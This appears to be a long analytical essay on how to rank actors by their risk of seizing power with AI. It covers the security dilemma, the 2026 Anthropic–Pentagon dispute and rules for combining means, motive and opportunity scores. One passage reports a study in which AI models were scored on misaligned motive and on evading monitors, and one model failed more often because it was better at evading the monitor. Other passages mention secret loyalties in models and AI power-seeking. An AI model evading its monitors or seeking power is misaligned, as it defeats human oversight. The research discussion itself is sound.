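Suppose two leaders share power, and each must decide whether to keep sharing it or try to grab it all. The table gives one leader's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented but fit a model in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013).

| | Rival shares | Rival grabs |
|---|---|---|
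| **Leader shares** | 10 | 0 |
| **Leader grabs** | 8 | 3 |

Both leaders like shared power best. Grabbing alone is worth only 8, because the winner then has to govern people who resent him.

Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will grab. Sharing is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, and grabbing is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 3*p*. Grabbing is better when 3*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 40%. More generally, suppose sharing beats grabbing by *b* points if the rival shares, and grabbing beats sharing by *c* points if the rival grabs. Grabbing is then better when *p* is above *b*/(*b* + *c*).

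If the leader puts the chance at 30%, sharing is worth 7 and grabbing 6.5, so he shares. If a warning raises his estimate to 45%, sharing is worth 5.5 and grabbing 5.75, so he grabs, even though what he wants hasn't changed.

Institutions can raise the threshold. If courts protected a leader whose rival had grabbed power, so that he got 2 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 67%. If the prospect of foreign sabotage cut the value of grabbing power alone from 8 to 5, the threshold would rise to 62.5%.

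Small doubts can destroy cooperation when the threshold is below 50%. Suppose each leader gets a slightly inaccurate report on how much AI favours whoever strikes first, and grabs if the report is alarming enough. A leader with the most alarming report on which he would still share thinks there is about an even chance that his rival's report is worse and that the rival will therefore grab. That is above the 40% threshold, so he grabs too. The same reasoning then applies to the next most alarming report, and so on until nobody shares. Even two leaders who are each certain that the other would return cooperation end up grabbing. Real leaders do not reason through so many steps, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the result as a metaphor for deep suspicion.

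Promises do little to help. A leader who plans to grab gets 8 if his rival shares and 3 if the rival also grabs, so he would promise to share no matter what he intended. Acharya and Ramsay found that talking beforehand often fails to restore cooperation in their model, though results were more promising in earlier models with a different kind of uncertainty. Inspections help more because they supply evidence. Jervis also recommends breaking a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

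### Ruling for everyone's good

The benevolent ruler's argument makes no mention of a rival:

1. I would govern better than the present institutions do.
2. I would still govern well once nobody could remove me.
3. So would whoever came after me.
4. So everyone would be better off if I took power.

In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the political economist Andrew Hall (2026) compares AI leaders with Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786 and believed in religious tolerance, a free press and the abolition of torture. Hall points out that nothing bound Frederick's successors to his values. Twenty years after Frederick's death, Napoleon broke the Prussian state within weeks.

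Frederick's record also casts doubt on the first two premises, because it suggests that a ruler can sincerely believe in his own goodness and still make exceptions for himself. In 1740 he published a book attacking Machiavelli's advice to princes, and a few months later he invaded Silesia, an Austrian province.

A ruler who built his values into AI systems to solve the problem of succession would also preserve his mistakes. Those systems could run indefinitely, whereas Frederick's subjects knew that his reign would end.

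Hall draws three principles from the history of constitutions: divide power, set limits that the parties have reason to keep, and build institutions that outlast individuals. He applies them to the document Anthropic calls a constitution for its model Claude. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic itself, but the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and can change it at will. Hall suggests starting with an outside board of five to seven people who could delay a model's release by 90 days.

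In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports arming democracies with AI, within limits, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have it. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and would therefore forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution, because he fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

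These limits address the second premise of the benevolent ruler's argument, since they are meant to restrain even a well-intentioned government. They do much less to ease the security dilemma. A ban on domestic surveillance protects Americans but does not reassure Beijing, especially as Amodei also wants democracies to outclass autocracies militarily and to weaken them from within. Jervis describes a similar oversight in 1949, when the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty.

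Amodei answers that a balance of power might not last, because a small lead could grow as each generation of AI helps build the next. He adds that even a stable balance would leave autocracies free to repress their own people. Both points are reasonable, but an autocrat could use the first to justify his own bid for the lead.

### What fear does to a motive score

Fear of rivals is another reason not to rely on a clean record. Someone who once turned down sole control may have done so when they saw no dangerous rival. OpenAI's founders, for instance, wrote in 2017 that they feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. A person with no history of misconduct can have the same kind of fear.

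The analyst should give each actor two motive scores, one for ordinary times and one for a time when the actor believes a worse rival is close to taking power. An executive who has refused sole control might get 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The analyst should use the same set of scores throughout a ranking and state which set it is.

Public statements are more useful for the second score than for the first, because people hide their ambitions but often talk openly about their fear of rivals. The analyst should look for claims that a particular rival's victory would be intolerable, or that normal rules cannot apply during a race. Some of these claims are salesmanship, since talk of a foreign threat can win contracts and discourage regulation.

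Warnings about rivals tend to raise several scores at once. If the heads of two companies each learn that the other is close to a breakthrough, both become more dangerous, but neither one's rank may rise, so anyone who looks only at the ranking would miss the change.

A published ranking can be such a warning. In Jervis's version of the stag hunt, hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one hunter says aloud that he distrusts another, the rest expect him to leave and become more likely to leave first. In the example of the two leaders, a respected ranking that put the rival at the top could raise the estimate from 30% to 45%. The rival would then see that people fear him and have more reason to strike first. A government could also cite the list to justify seizing a company.

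Keeping the ranking secret would avoid this, but outsiders could not correct its errors. A better compromise is to publish which offices and conditions are dangerous, and the precautions that would bind every candidate, but not precise scores for named rivals.

### Telling a sincere reason from a pretext

A leader's conduct alone seldom shows whether he is afraid or ambitious. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, notes that hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile acts. Even with access to Soviet and American archives, he reached a mixed verdict. He found that the arms race had elements of a security dilemma, but that the root of the conflict was a clash of social systems. The United States would gladly have preserved the existing order, while Soviet leaders wanted and expected more.

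Jervis's account suggests testing a leader's motive by offering measures that make everyone safer, which a leader who wants only security should welcome. Suppose a president says he needs sole command of military AI because a general is plotting against him. Congress could offer a system in which neither man can give an order without a second person's approval. If the president refuses and cannot suggest another arrangement that would bind them both, his fear of the general is probably a pretext. Similarly, a company that says it cannot accept outside review because its rivals won't could promise, as Hall proposes, to accept it as soon as they do.

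An assessor can also check whether the powers fit the danger and whether the leader gives them up when the danger passes. Fear of a foreign cyberattack may justify faster decisions on network defence, but it doesn't explain why a president needs to control the electoral commission. Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project is good evidence that his reason for joining was sincere.

None of these checks is conclusive. A frightened leader may reject a fair offer because he expects the other side to cheat, and a cunning one may accept inspections he knows how to evade. Sincerity also doesn't make a seizure of power legitimate or lower the motive score.

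Scoring motive mainly helps in choosing a response, because reassurance may calm a frightened leader but will only encourage an ambitious one. In the 1930s Britain treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, a policy that Jervis says helped to destroy Europe. When the analyst can't tell which kind of leader it is, divided command is safer than concessions or threats, because it restrains an ambitious leader and protects a frightened one from his rivals.

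## Scoring opportunity: crises, secrecy and weak checks

A leader with an army, powerful AI and a wish to rule alone may still do nothing for years if judges, officers and journalists would all resist at once. Many of the conditions that would weaken or slow this resistance appear in public records.

Six openings matter most for AI power concentration.

| Opening | How it helps | A sign to look for |
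|---|---|---|
| War or emergency powers | One person can act without a vote, and critics look disloyal | The legislature renews an emergency without setting an end date |
| Rushed military adoption of AI | Armies deploy systems before checking whom they obey | Units use a system before independent testers report on it |
| Secrecy around AI projects | Opponents don't know what they face | Legislators learn about a new model no earlier than the public does |
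| Courts or legislatures that cannot enforce their decisions | An illegal order stands for long enough to succeed | Officials ignore a court's deadline and nobody pays a penalty |
| A public that cannot tell what is happening | People don't resist what they haven't noticed | Surveys find wide disagreement about a checkable fact, such as who gave an order |
| Elites who gain from staying quiet | Those best placed to object have a reason not to | Rivals take a punished company's contracts and say nothing in its defence |

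The analyst has to score opportunity separately for each actor, because the same opening can help one and not another. Emergency powers are useful to a president but do little for the head of an AI company. Secrecy inside the company helps its chief executive and may endanger the president. One event can also create several openings. A war can bring emergency powers, hurried purchases of AI and more secrecy, and an analyst who counts these as three independent findings will exaggerate the score.

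### Chance, design and duration

Some openings arise by chance, such as an attack by a foreign country. Actors create others themselves, as when a president dismisses the inspectors who would have examined his AI systems. To tell them apart, the analyst can ask whether the opening would exist if the actor had done nothing. Many cases are mixed. A president may have had no part in starting an emergency but be entirely responsible for extending it to three years.

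The distinction matters because creating an opening is also evidence of motive, and it usually takes visible steps that give opponents some warning. But people who had no part in creating an opening can also use it. If a president weakens the courts for his own convenience, his successor can exploit their weakness too, and perhaps so can a general who wants to remove him.

Short openings mainly help actors who have already prepared. If a cyberattack cut off a capital's phone networks for three days, a general with loyal drones could use the confusion, but an executive who needed two more years to build robots could not. A lasting opening, such as a years-long court backlog, gives an actor time to acquire what he lacks.

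Short openings are easy to overlook because there may be none when the analyst assigns the score. To take an invented figure, if a country has a 5% chance of a grave emergency each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A score for the next decade should include that risk even if the country is calm now.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

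A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested how well AI suppliers, courts and the executive restrain one another. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

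Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under both Section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and a broader supply-chain law from 2018.

The government had a serious case. Voters can hold a president responsible for how the country fights, but they cannot remove a company's directors. AFPI, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, objected to a supplier having a "private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might build its own moral judgments into a new version of Claude without telling anyone. This resembles the fear of secret loyalties, and it is reasonable for any army that relies on AI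 it cannot fully inspect. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the episode.

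Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave the court evidence that it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

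### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, in San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and violated Section 3252. She noted that Michael's four-page justification was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

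A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The announcement did not by itself break Lin's order, which had struck down only the designation under Section 3252. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) pointed out that the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. Readers who saw only the Washington Examiner's headline, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, could easily have mistaken the announcement for defiance.

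On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The majority held that the law applies to a supplier that might limit how its product works, even if the supplier's intentions are noble. The majority was concerned that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause military operations to fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

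On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

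### How well each check held

The Pentagon could still get AI from other suppliers after Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Trump's order (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). By 10 September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and the effort to move the rest was fast-tracked (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One supplier's refusal can restrain a government only if the others also refuse or switching takes a long time.

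Anthropic's restrictions were also weak because they existed only in a contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have needed a leak to learn of a violation. It is unclear from the dispute whether the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for either purpose or only objected to a company forbidding them. Other suppliers will have noticed that refusing can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

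Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order. That is fairly quick for a court, but plotters can finish a military coup in far less time. The government obeyed the ruling for more than five months, which is good evidence that it will comply with a judge. However, complying was easy in this case, because Lin had left the Pentagon free to change suppliers and it was already doing so.

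War weakened the judicial check too. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during "an active military conflict" (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The case also shows the advantage of having several legal powers. Hegseth used two laws, and only one of the designations had to survive to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

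Officials inside the executive offered little visible resistance. Several agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post, and State Department staff passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". However, cancelling a software contract is a far smaller step for an official than arresting a judge, so their obedience is weak evidence of how they would respond to a coup.

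The executive branch proved to be a strong check on AI companies. It threatened much of a leading company's business within a week, which should lower the opportunity score of any chief executive planning to confront the government openly. But the branch was less united than it looked. The NSA was using Mythos in April, and in September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic" the day before Michael repeated that the company was a risk.

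Many influential people did speak up. The appeals court received briefs supporting Anthropic from former military leaders, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google. AFPI filed the only brief supporting the government. OpenAI gained a contract from its rival's punishment, but some of its staff still objected publicly, which an analyst who looked only at companies would have missed.

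### Recent compliance, not the constitution

When scoring opportunity, a country's checks are better judged by listing recent decisions against the actor, or against others in the same post, and recording whether the officeholder obeyed, how long they took and what they gave up by obeying. The usual error is to judge the checks by the country's constitution, but many autocracies have constitutions that promise independent courts and free elections.

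How much a ruling constrains the government matters because even a leader who intends to seize power will obey orders that don't get in his way. Suppose a government has obeyed 19 of the last 20 rulings against it but disobeyed the one on control of the electoral commission. Its compliance rate is 95%, but the ruling it disobeyed is the best guide to how it would behave if a court threatened its hold on power.

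Compliance can also vary by subject. The US government obeyed Lin's injunction, but the legal publication Lawfare tracks its non-compliance in habeas corpus cases, in which judges decide whether a detention is lawful. An analyst interested in coups should give more weight to compliance on detention, elections and command of troops than on procurement.

The same applies to legislatures. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to consider milder measures before excluding a supplier and to explain the decision to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered. Anyone who scored Congress from the statute alone would have given it credit for a check that was mostly a formality.

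On the three-level scale, an actor should score 0.2 for opportunity only if an institution recently stopped him, or someone in the same position, from doing something he badly wanted, and no emergency is under way. He should score 0.8 only if there are at least two openings with separate causes that he could use at the same time. Checks that nobody has seriously tested get 0.5.

### When an opening creates the motive

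If Davidson and colleagues are right that some leaders may consider seizing power only when a clear opening appears, opportunity affects how many people try as well as how many succeed. Suppose a leader has a 2% chance of attempting a takeover in ordinary times and a 20% chance of succeeding if he does. In a crisis these become 10% and 60%. His chance of taking power rises from 0.4% to 6%, which is fifteen times as high. An analyst who assumed that his motive stayed the same would calculate only 1.2% for the crisis. (These numbers are invented.)

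Coup attempts are more common during government crises, which fits this suggestion. But this pattern doesn't show whether leaders acquire the ambition during a crisis or had it all along and were waiting. The analyst should therefore note beside the motive score how much a clear opening might raise it.

Reducing opportunities to seize power can help prevent a takeover without anyone having to identify the future plotter. An emergency law can expire after 30 days unless the legislature votes to renew it, and an army can require independent tests of whose orders an AI system follows, even in wartime. Such rules are easier to pass before a crisis, when no leader yet knows that he would benefit from their absence. But governments sometimes need to act fast, and AI projects need some secrecy to protect their models from thieves, so it is usually better to limit emergency powers and secrecy than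 to abolish them.

Removing one opportunity may be enough to stop a leader whose ambition depended on it. But someone who already wants to rule alone will look for another opportunity or try to create one, so restraining that person also requires limiting their means.

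## Combining the scores: multiply, add or set minimums

A general may have a loyal army and face weak courts but have no wish to govern. His place in the ranking depends on how the analyst combines his scores for means, motive and opportunity. A compensatory rule lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another, so his army offsets his lack of motive. Under a multiplicative rule, a factor near zero brings the total near zero, so he falls towards the bottom.

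Neither rule fits every stage of a takeover. Strong ambition can make up for weak means when an actor decides whether to try, but it can't make the attempt succeed.

### How each rule treats a low score

The average is the sum of the three scores divided by three, and the product is the three scores multiplied together. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, which puts the result on the same scale as the scores. The minimum is the lowest of the three. The table shows the result of each rule for the general and for an official with middling scores.

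| Rule | General (0.9, 0.05, 0.9) | Official (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| Geometric mean | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The general comes first only under the average. The product and the geometric mean always give the same order, because a larger product has a larger cube root. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so cutting the general's means from 0.9 to 0.1 would leave his total at 0.05.

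An analyst can also give some factors more weight. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that combines an AI model's safety score *s* with a measure of its capability *c* as *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. Users set the weight *w* between 0 (only safety counts) and 1 (only capability counts). The tool's worst-case setting takes the model's lowest score on each test item, then averages these scores.

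Multiplying scores causes trouble when one of them is zero. In *FRAME* (2025), a method for rating attacks on machine-learning systems, a zero for impact or for any part of feasibility makes the whole risk zero. That is sensible if the attack is impossible. But Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that a zero cancels every other property of a risk, however extreme, and that a risk that exists should never score zero. Starting the three-level scale at 0.2 avoids this problem.

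### Threat as capability times intent

Defence analysts have multiplied capability by intent for decades. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the habit to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". If either is zero, nobody perceives a threat. Singer wanted states to reduce capability by handing their weapons to the United Nations, but, as Greenhough notes, the Cold War threat disappeared because the Soviet Union collapsed and the intent went with it. Most of the weapons remained, so the threat could return as soon as the intent did. Similarly, an actor whose total is low only because of a low motive score could become a threat as soon as its motive changes.

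Other analysts add the scores. *Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Telemetry Enabled Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2019) rates possible attackers of pacemakers from 1 to 4 on capacity, opportunity and motivation, then adds the three ratings. An attacker rated 4, 4 and 1 gets the same total, 9, as one rated 3 on everything. Multiplying would give the first attacker 16 and the second 27.

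The political scientist Bear Braumoeller worked on a related problem in the study of war. Theory and case studies conflicted with statistical studies on how capabilities and willingness lead states to start disputes. Ordinary regressions add up the contributions of different causes, which is a poor fit for a theory in which a state needs both capabilities and willingness. Braumoeller (2003), in *Causal Complexity and the Study of Politics*, offered Boolean logit and probit as an alternative. These models estimate a separate hidden probability for each cause, then combine them as the theory specifies. If an outcome needs both causes, the model multiplies the two probabilities.

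If either cause is enough, the formula is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). *MLBOOLEAN* (Braumoeller, 2004) uses the example of heart failure, which either diet or smoking can cause. If the chances are 10% and 20%, the combined chance is 28%. The same formula suits an actor with two independent routes to power, such as an executive who could plant secret loyalties or build a robot army.

Later work found some support for this approach. Braumoeller and Carson (2011), in *Political Irrelevance, Democracy, and the Limits of Militarized Conflict*, reanalysed a well-known study of how disputes begin, looking at pairs of democracies and at pairs of countries that are "politically irrelevant" to each other, which usually means that they share no border and neither is a major power. These conditions set an upper limit on the chance of conflict, whatever the other causes, rather than subtracting a fixed amount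 from it. The evidence concerns states rather than plotters, but a plotter's weak means plausibly limit the chance of a takeover in the same way.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 AI models for misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring. They averaged the scores within each factor and multiplied the three averages. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates in 20 simulated scenarios, and of 0.57 when each model was paired with each scenario separately. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

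These correlations show that the combined score is useful, but they are weak evidence that multiplying is better than adding, because a sum of the same scores might have tracked the failures about as well. Huang and colleagues also counted a failure only when a model both achieved the harmful objective and escaped the monitor. This definition favours a rule that requires both.

### What happened when the UN stopped averaging

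The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines health, education and income in its Human Development Index. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean of the three scores, so a country could make up for short lives with enough extra schooling. Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010), in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, a background paper for that year's Human Development Report, proposed the geometric mean instead, and UNDP adopted it. A country now raises its index most by improving its lowest score.

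Using the geometric mean instead of the average makes little difference to a country with fairly even scores. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.515, and the average would be 0.525.

It made a much bigger difference to very poor countries. The economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the index. The amount was 51 cents in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries (Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*). Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that a few cents raised it by a large proportion. Ravallion agreed that the old average had been a dubious choice, but thought that UNDP had not considered which trade-offs were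 acceptable.

Multiplying means, motive and opportunity also creates implicit trade-offs between them. For an actor who scores 0.9 for means and 0.1 for motive, raising motive by 0.01 increases the product as much as raising means by 0.09. The result therefore depends most on small differences at the bottom of the motive scale, where the evidence is worst.

Critics also complained that the new formula lowered the scores of many African countries. A defender replied, in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, that people should judge a method by its principles rather than by whether they like its conclusions. An analyst of AI power concentration can follow this advice by choosing the rule before calculating anyone's total, which makes it harder to favor a rule because it ranks a disliked president first.

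UNDP still uses an ordinary average within education, which lets expected schooling for children make up for low schooling among adults. Scoring means requires similar judgement about which resources can substitute for each other. Tax revenue and a private fortune can both pay for robots, so an actor with plenty of one loses little by lacking the other, and the higher score is the better guide. Running AI requires both chips and electricity, so the lower of those two scores should count.

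### Three actors, two opposite orders

Three hypothetical actors, A, B and C, have scores in finer steps than the three-level scale allows. A could be the head of a powerful government who shows little wish to rule illegitimately. B is moderate on means, motive and opportunity. C is very ambitious but has limited means and few opportunities.

| Actor | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Average | Product | Minimum |
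|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.076 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.108 | 0.3 |

The averages give the order A, C, B, and the products give exactly the reverse. The minimums agree with the products.

Now suppose that the analyst has misjudged A's motive, which should be 0.3. A's product triples to 0.228 and puts A first by a wide margin. A much smaller correction would also change the order, since A overtakes C when its motive score passes 0.14 and B when it passes 0.16. The order of all three therefore depends on measuring a leader's ambition more precisely than anyone can.

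Multiplying therefore makes the judgement of A's character decisive, even though motive is the factor that outsiders find hardest to observe. Averaging hides this problem, since A ranks first whether we score A's motive at 0.1 or 0.3, but only because it gives A's lack of ambition too little weight.

### A chain of chances

Probabilities give a firmer reason to multiply. If a takeover needs an opening, the chance that an actor takes power is:

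chance of an opening × chance of an attempt, given the opening × chance of success, given the attempt and the opening

In the earlier example, an invented leader's chance of attempting a takeover rises from 2% in ordinary times to 10% in a crisis, and his chance of success rises from 20% to 60%. If those figures apply to a decade with a 40% chance of a grave crisis, the chance that he takes power during one is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 2.4%. The chance that he takes power without a crisis is 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.24%, so the total is about 2.6%.

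Each chance in this calculation already takes account of the steps before it, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The leader's overall chance of an attempt, with or without a crisis, is 5.2%. Using that figure instead of 10% in the first calculation would give 1.2%, half the correct result.

Means affect both the decision to try and the chance of success, motive mainly affects the decision, and opportunity can affect every link in the chain. Because these factors don't match the chain's three links one-to-one, multiplying their scores is only a rough substitute for the chain. It is useful when the analyst has no basis for estimating the chances of each link.

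### When an actor decides to try

The middle link depends on what the actor stands to gain and lose. Let *V* be the gain from success compared with staying put, *C* the loss from failure, and *p* the actor's own estimate of the chance of success. An attempt is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. This is above zero when *p*(*V* + *C*) is greater than *C*, so the actor tries when

*p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*)

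Setting *V* equal to *C* gives the 50% threshold that Zhu proposed for coup plotters.

A colonel for whom ruling would be worth four times what he would lose by failing has a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. With a 25% chance of success he will try, although he will probably fail. A general who would lose three times as much as he could gain has a threshold of 75%, so he will not try even with a 60% chance, more than twice the colonel's.

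If the colonel became so ambitious that ruling was worth 19 times the loss, his threshold would fall to 5%, but his chance of success would still be 25%. Once he is sure to try, more ambition doesn't make him more likely to take power unless it also leads him to gather more troops. Overconfidence has much the same effect as ambition, because it makes him more likely to try by raising the chance he believes he has, without changing his real chance.

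Means and ambition can fully make up for each other in the decision to try. The condition for trying means that the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the ratio of gain to loss, *V*/*C*, must exceed 1. Doubling that ratio therefore offsets halving the odds. An actor with a 95% chance of success has odds of 19 to 1, so he will try even if the gain is only slightly more than a nineteenth of the loss. Someone with very strong means may therefore try even with very little ambition, which is a reason to worry about actor A.

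This simple threshold leaves out scruples. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates an agent's ambition and fear of failure from its satisfaction with the alternative and its dislike of the steps required. His human example is an employee with a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million. She may like her present job, she would have to lie and steal, and she would have to live on the run even if she succeeded.

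Her satisfaction and the drawbacks of life on the run both reduce *V*. Her dislike of lying and stealing can be added as a further cost, *I*, which she bears whether or not she succeeds. The threshold then becomes (*C* + *I*)/(*V* + *C*). For the colonel, with *V* = 4 and *C* = 1, an *I* of 2 raises the threshold from 20% to 60%. An *I* of 4 raises it to 100%, so he will not try, however strong his army is.

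The analyst should therefore ask why an actor's motive is low. Better AI can remove a leader's fear that a seizure of power would fail, but it may not change his belief that seizing power would be wrong. But Carlsmith warns that an agent with many easy routes to power can probably find one that doesn't violate its scruples. For example, a president who would never order troops to fire on a crowd might accept a quiet change to an electoral commission's software.

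### Factors that cause one another

An analyst who uses the chain can account for links between the factors while estimating them, for example by asking how likely an attempt would be during a crisis. If the factors are scored separately, the analyst has to adjust for those links afterwards.

Suppose a president dismisses the inspector who audits military AI and leaves the post empty. The analyst raises both motive and opportunity from 0.5 to 0.8 and keeps means at 0.5, so the product rises from 0.125 to 0.32. Raising both scores is not double counting if the dismissal shows ambition and also leaves the systems unchecked. But the president may have had an innocent reason. In that case, motive should return to 0.5 but opportunity should stay at 0.8 because the post is still empty, which makes the product 0.2. If both explanations are equally likely, the average of the two products, 0.26, is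 a fair compromise.

Krisper notes that two factors that always move together give no more information than either one alone. Factors that move in opposite directions are a bigger problem, and he cites work by the risk analyst Anthony Cox showing that a scoring system that ignores such negative correlations can produce results worse than random.

Military funding may make soldiers more able to seize power but less inclined to. A rich, contented army might score 0.8 for means and 0.2 for motive, and a poor, resentful one the reverse. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.16 for both armies before considering opportunity, but they need different precautions. More pay might calm the second army but would do little about the first, so the analyst should publish the three scores beside any total.

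### Multiplying labels

The scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are only names for low, middle and high. They form an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without measuring the distances between them. Krisper notes that neither adding nor multiplying is well defined on such a scale, though people routinely do both. Nobody would multiply "high risk" by "low severity", but replacing the words with 3 and 1 makes the calculation look valid.

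The numbers chosen for low, middle and high can decide the ranking. If the analyst uses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, an actor with high means, high opportunity and low motive has a product of 0.128, just ahead of the 0.125 for an actor with three middle scores. If the analyst uses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the products are 0.081 and 0.125, and the order reverses with no change in the evidence. Rounding A, B and C to the first scale gives 0.128, 0.125 and 0.080, which moves A from last place to first.

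Coarse levels can also hide very large differences. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) shows that multiplying the classes in a typical security assessment can give two scenarios the same score even though their real risks differ almost a thousandfold. Sometimes the smaller risk is ranked higher. In an example Krisper takes from Cox and colleagues, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard rates the weekly spill as the greater risk, but the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

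Adding doesn't solve this. Under the car industry's safety standard, engineers add their ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, and Krisper describes those scales as logarithmic. If each step up a scale means a tenfold increase, adding the ranks is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. So it makes sense to argue about whether to add or multiply only after the analyst has said what the numbers measure.

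Multiplying scores properly also requires a meaningful zero on each scale. UNDP sets the zero for life expectancy at 20 years because no country had a lower figure in the twentieth century. There is no comparable fact for setting the zero on a scale of ambition.

If one actor scores at least as high as another on every factor, and higher on at least one, it should rank higher whether the analyst adds or multiplies the scores. This ranking stays the same if the rating levels are given different numbers in the same order. When each actor scores higher on some factor, a small difference between their products should count as a tie.

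### A rule for each purpose

| Purpose | Rule to use |
|---|---|
| Shortening a long list of candidates | A minimum level of means |
| Early warning of attempts | The attempt threshold, including scruples |
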